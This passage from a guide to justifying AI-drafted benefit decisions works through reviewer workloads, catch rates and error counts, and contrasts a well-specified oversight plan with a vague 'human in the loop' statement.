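| What would change the decision? | The office will draw an extra sample after any software update or change in law. If reviewers find errors with a shared cause, it will hold similar drafts and search past cases. It will hold all letters if the daily denial rate falls below 14.6% or rises above 25.4%. If reviewers catch less than 70% of planted errors in a quarterly test, officials will decide every claim the AI would deny from the record, with help from eight colleagues in other teams. |

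A reader can check much of this with a calculator. Reviewing 2,300 drafts a month for half an hour each takes 1,150 of the 1,200 hours available. Reviewers who catch 80% of 150 wrongful denials miss 30, and false corrections in the sample of grants add about three more. If the true catch rate is between 74% and 85%, the total number of wrongful denials remaining will be between about 25 and 42.

A reader can also disagree with the page's justification. The plan leads to more wrongful grants than the 150 the office would issue with no review, because reviewers will turn some correct denials into grants. The director decided that preventing nearly 120 wrongful denials is worth this, but somebody who cares more about public money could object. The page also leaves out people who give up before the system drafts a decision, and the independent reviewer should have raised that too.

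### A weak justification

Now suppose the office has nine reviewers who approve all 10,000 drafts, and it writes this instead:

> The office uses AI to make faster and more consistent decisions. AI supports our staff and never replaces them. A trained official reviews every decision before release, so a human is always in the loop. We monitor the system regularly and improve it where appropriate. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal. Our staff remain fully accountable, and we consider the remaining risk low.

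Every sentence could be true, and the office could truthfully report monitoring, training and an appeal process in the federal inventory. Asking more specific questions would reveal the problems.

| Question | What an honest answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| What did the office compare the AI with? | Nothing, so the decisions may be faster and consistently wrong. |
| How long does a reviewer have for each draft? | About six and a half minutes, because nine reviewers have 1,080 hours for 10,000 drafts. |
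| How many planted errors do reviewers catch? | The office has never tested them. If they catch half, it still makes about 247 wrong decisions a month. |
| How many of the reviewers' changes are right? | Nobody has checked. On the office's usual assumptions, 97 of about 247 changes spoil a correct draft. |
| How often is "regularly"? | Once a year, in December. |
| Who can stop the system, and what happens the next day? | Only the director can. Without AI, the nine reviewers could decide 54 of the day's 500 claims. |
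| Who accepts the remaining errors? | No named person, so the blame is likely to fall on the reviewers. |
| What result would make the office change its plan? | It has not chosen one. |

The question about time is the best one to start with, because an outsider can estimate the answer from just the numbers of drafts and reviewers. That estimate can show that careful review is impossible, but finding out whether reviewers do the job well requires a test, such as planting errors in the drafts.

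Detailed figures can also mislead. An office can raise its catch rate by planting easy errors, or leave difficult cases off the list from which it draws its random sample. The independent reviewer should therefore see the planted drafts and the sampling list, and decide some of the files again without knowing the office's decisions.
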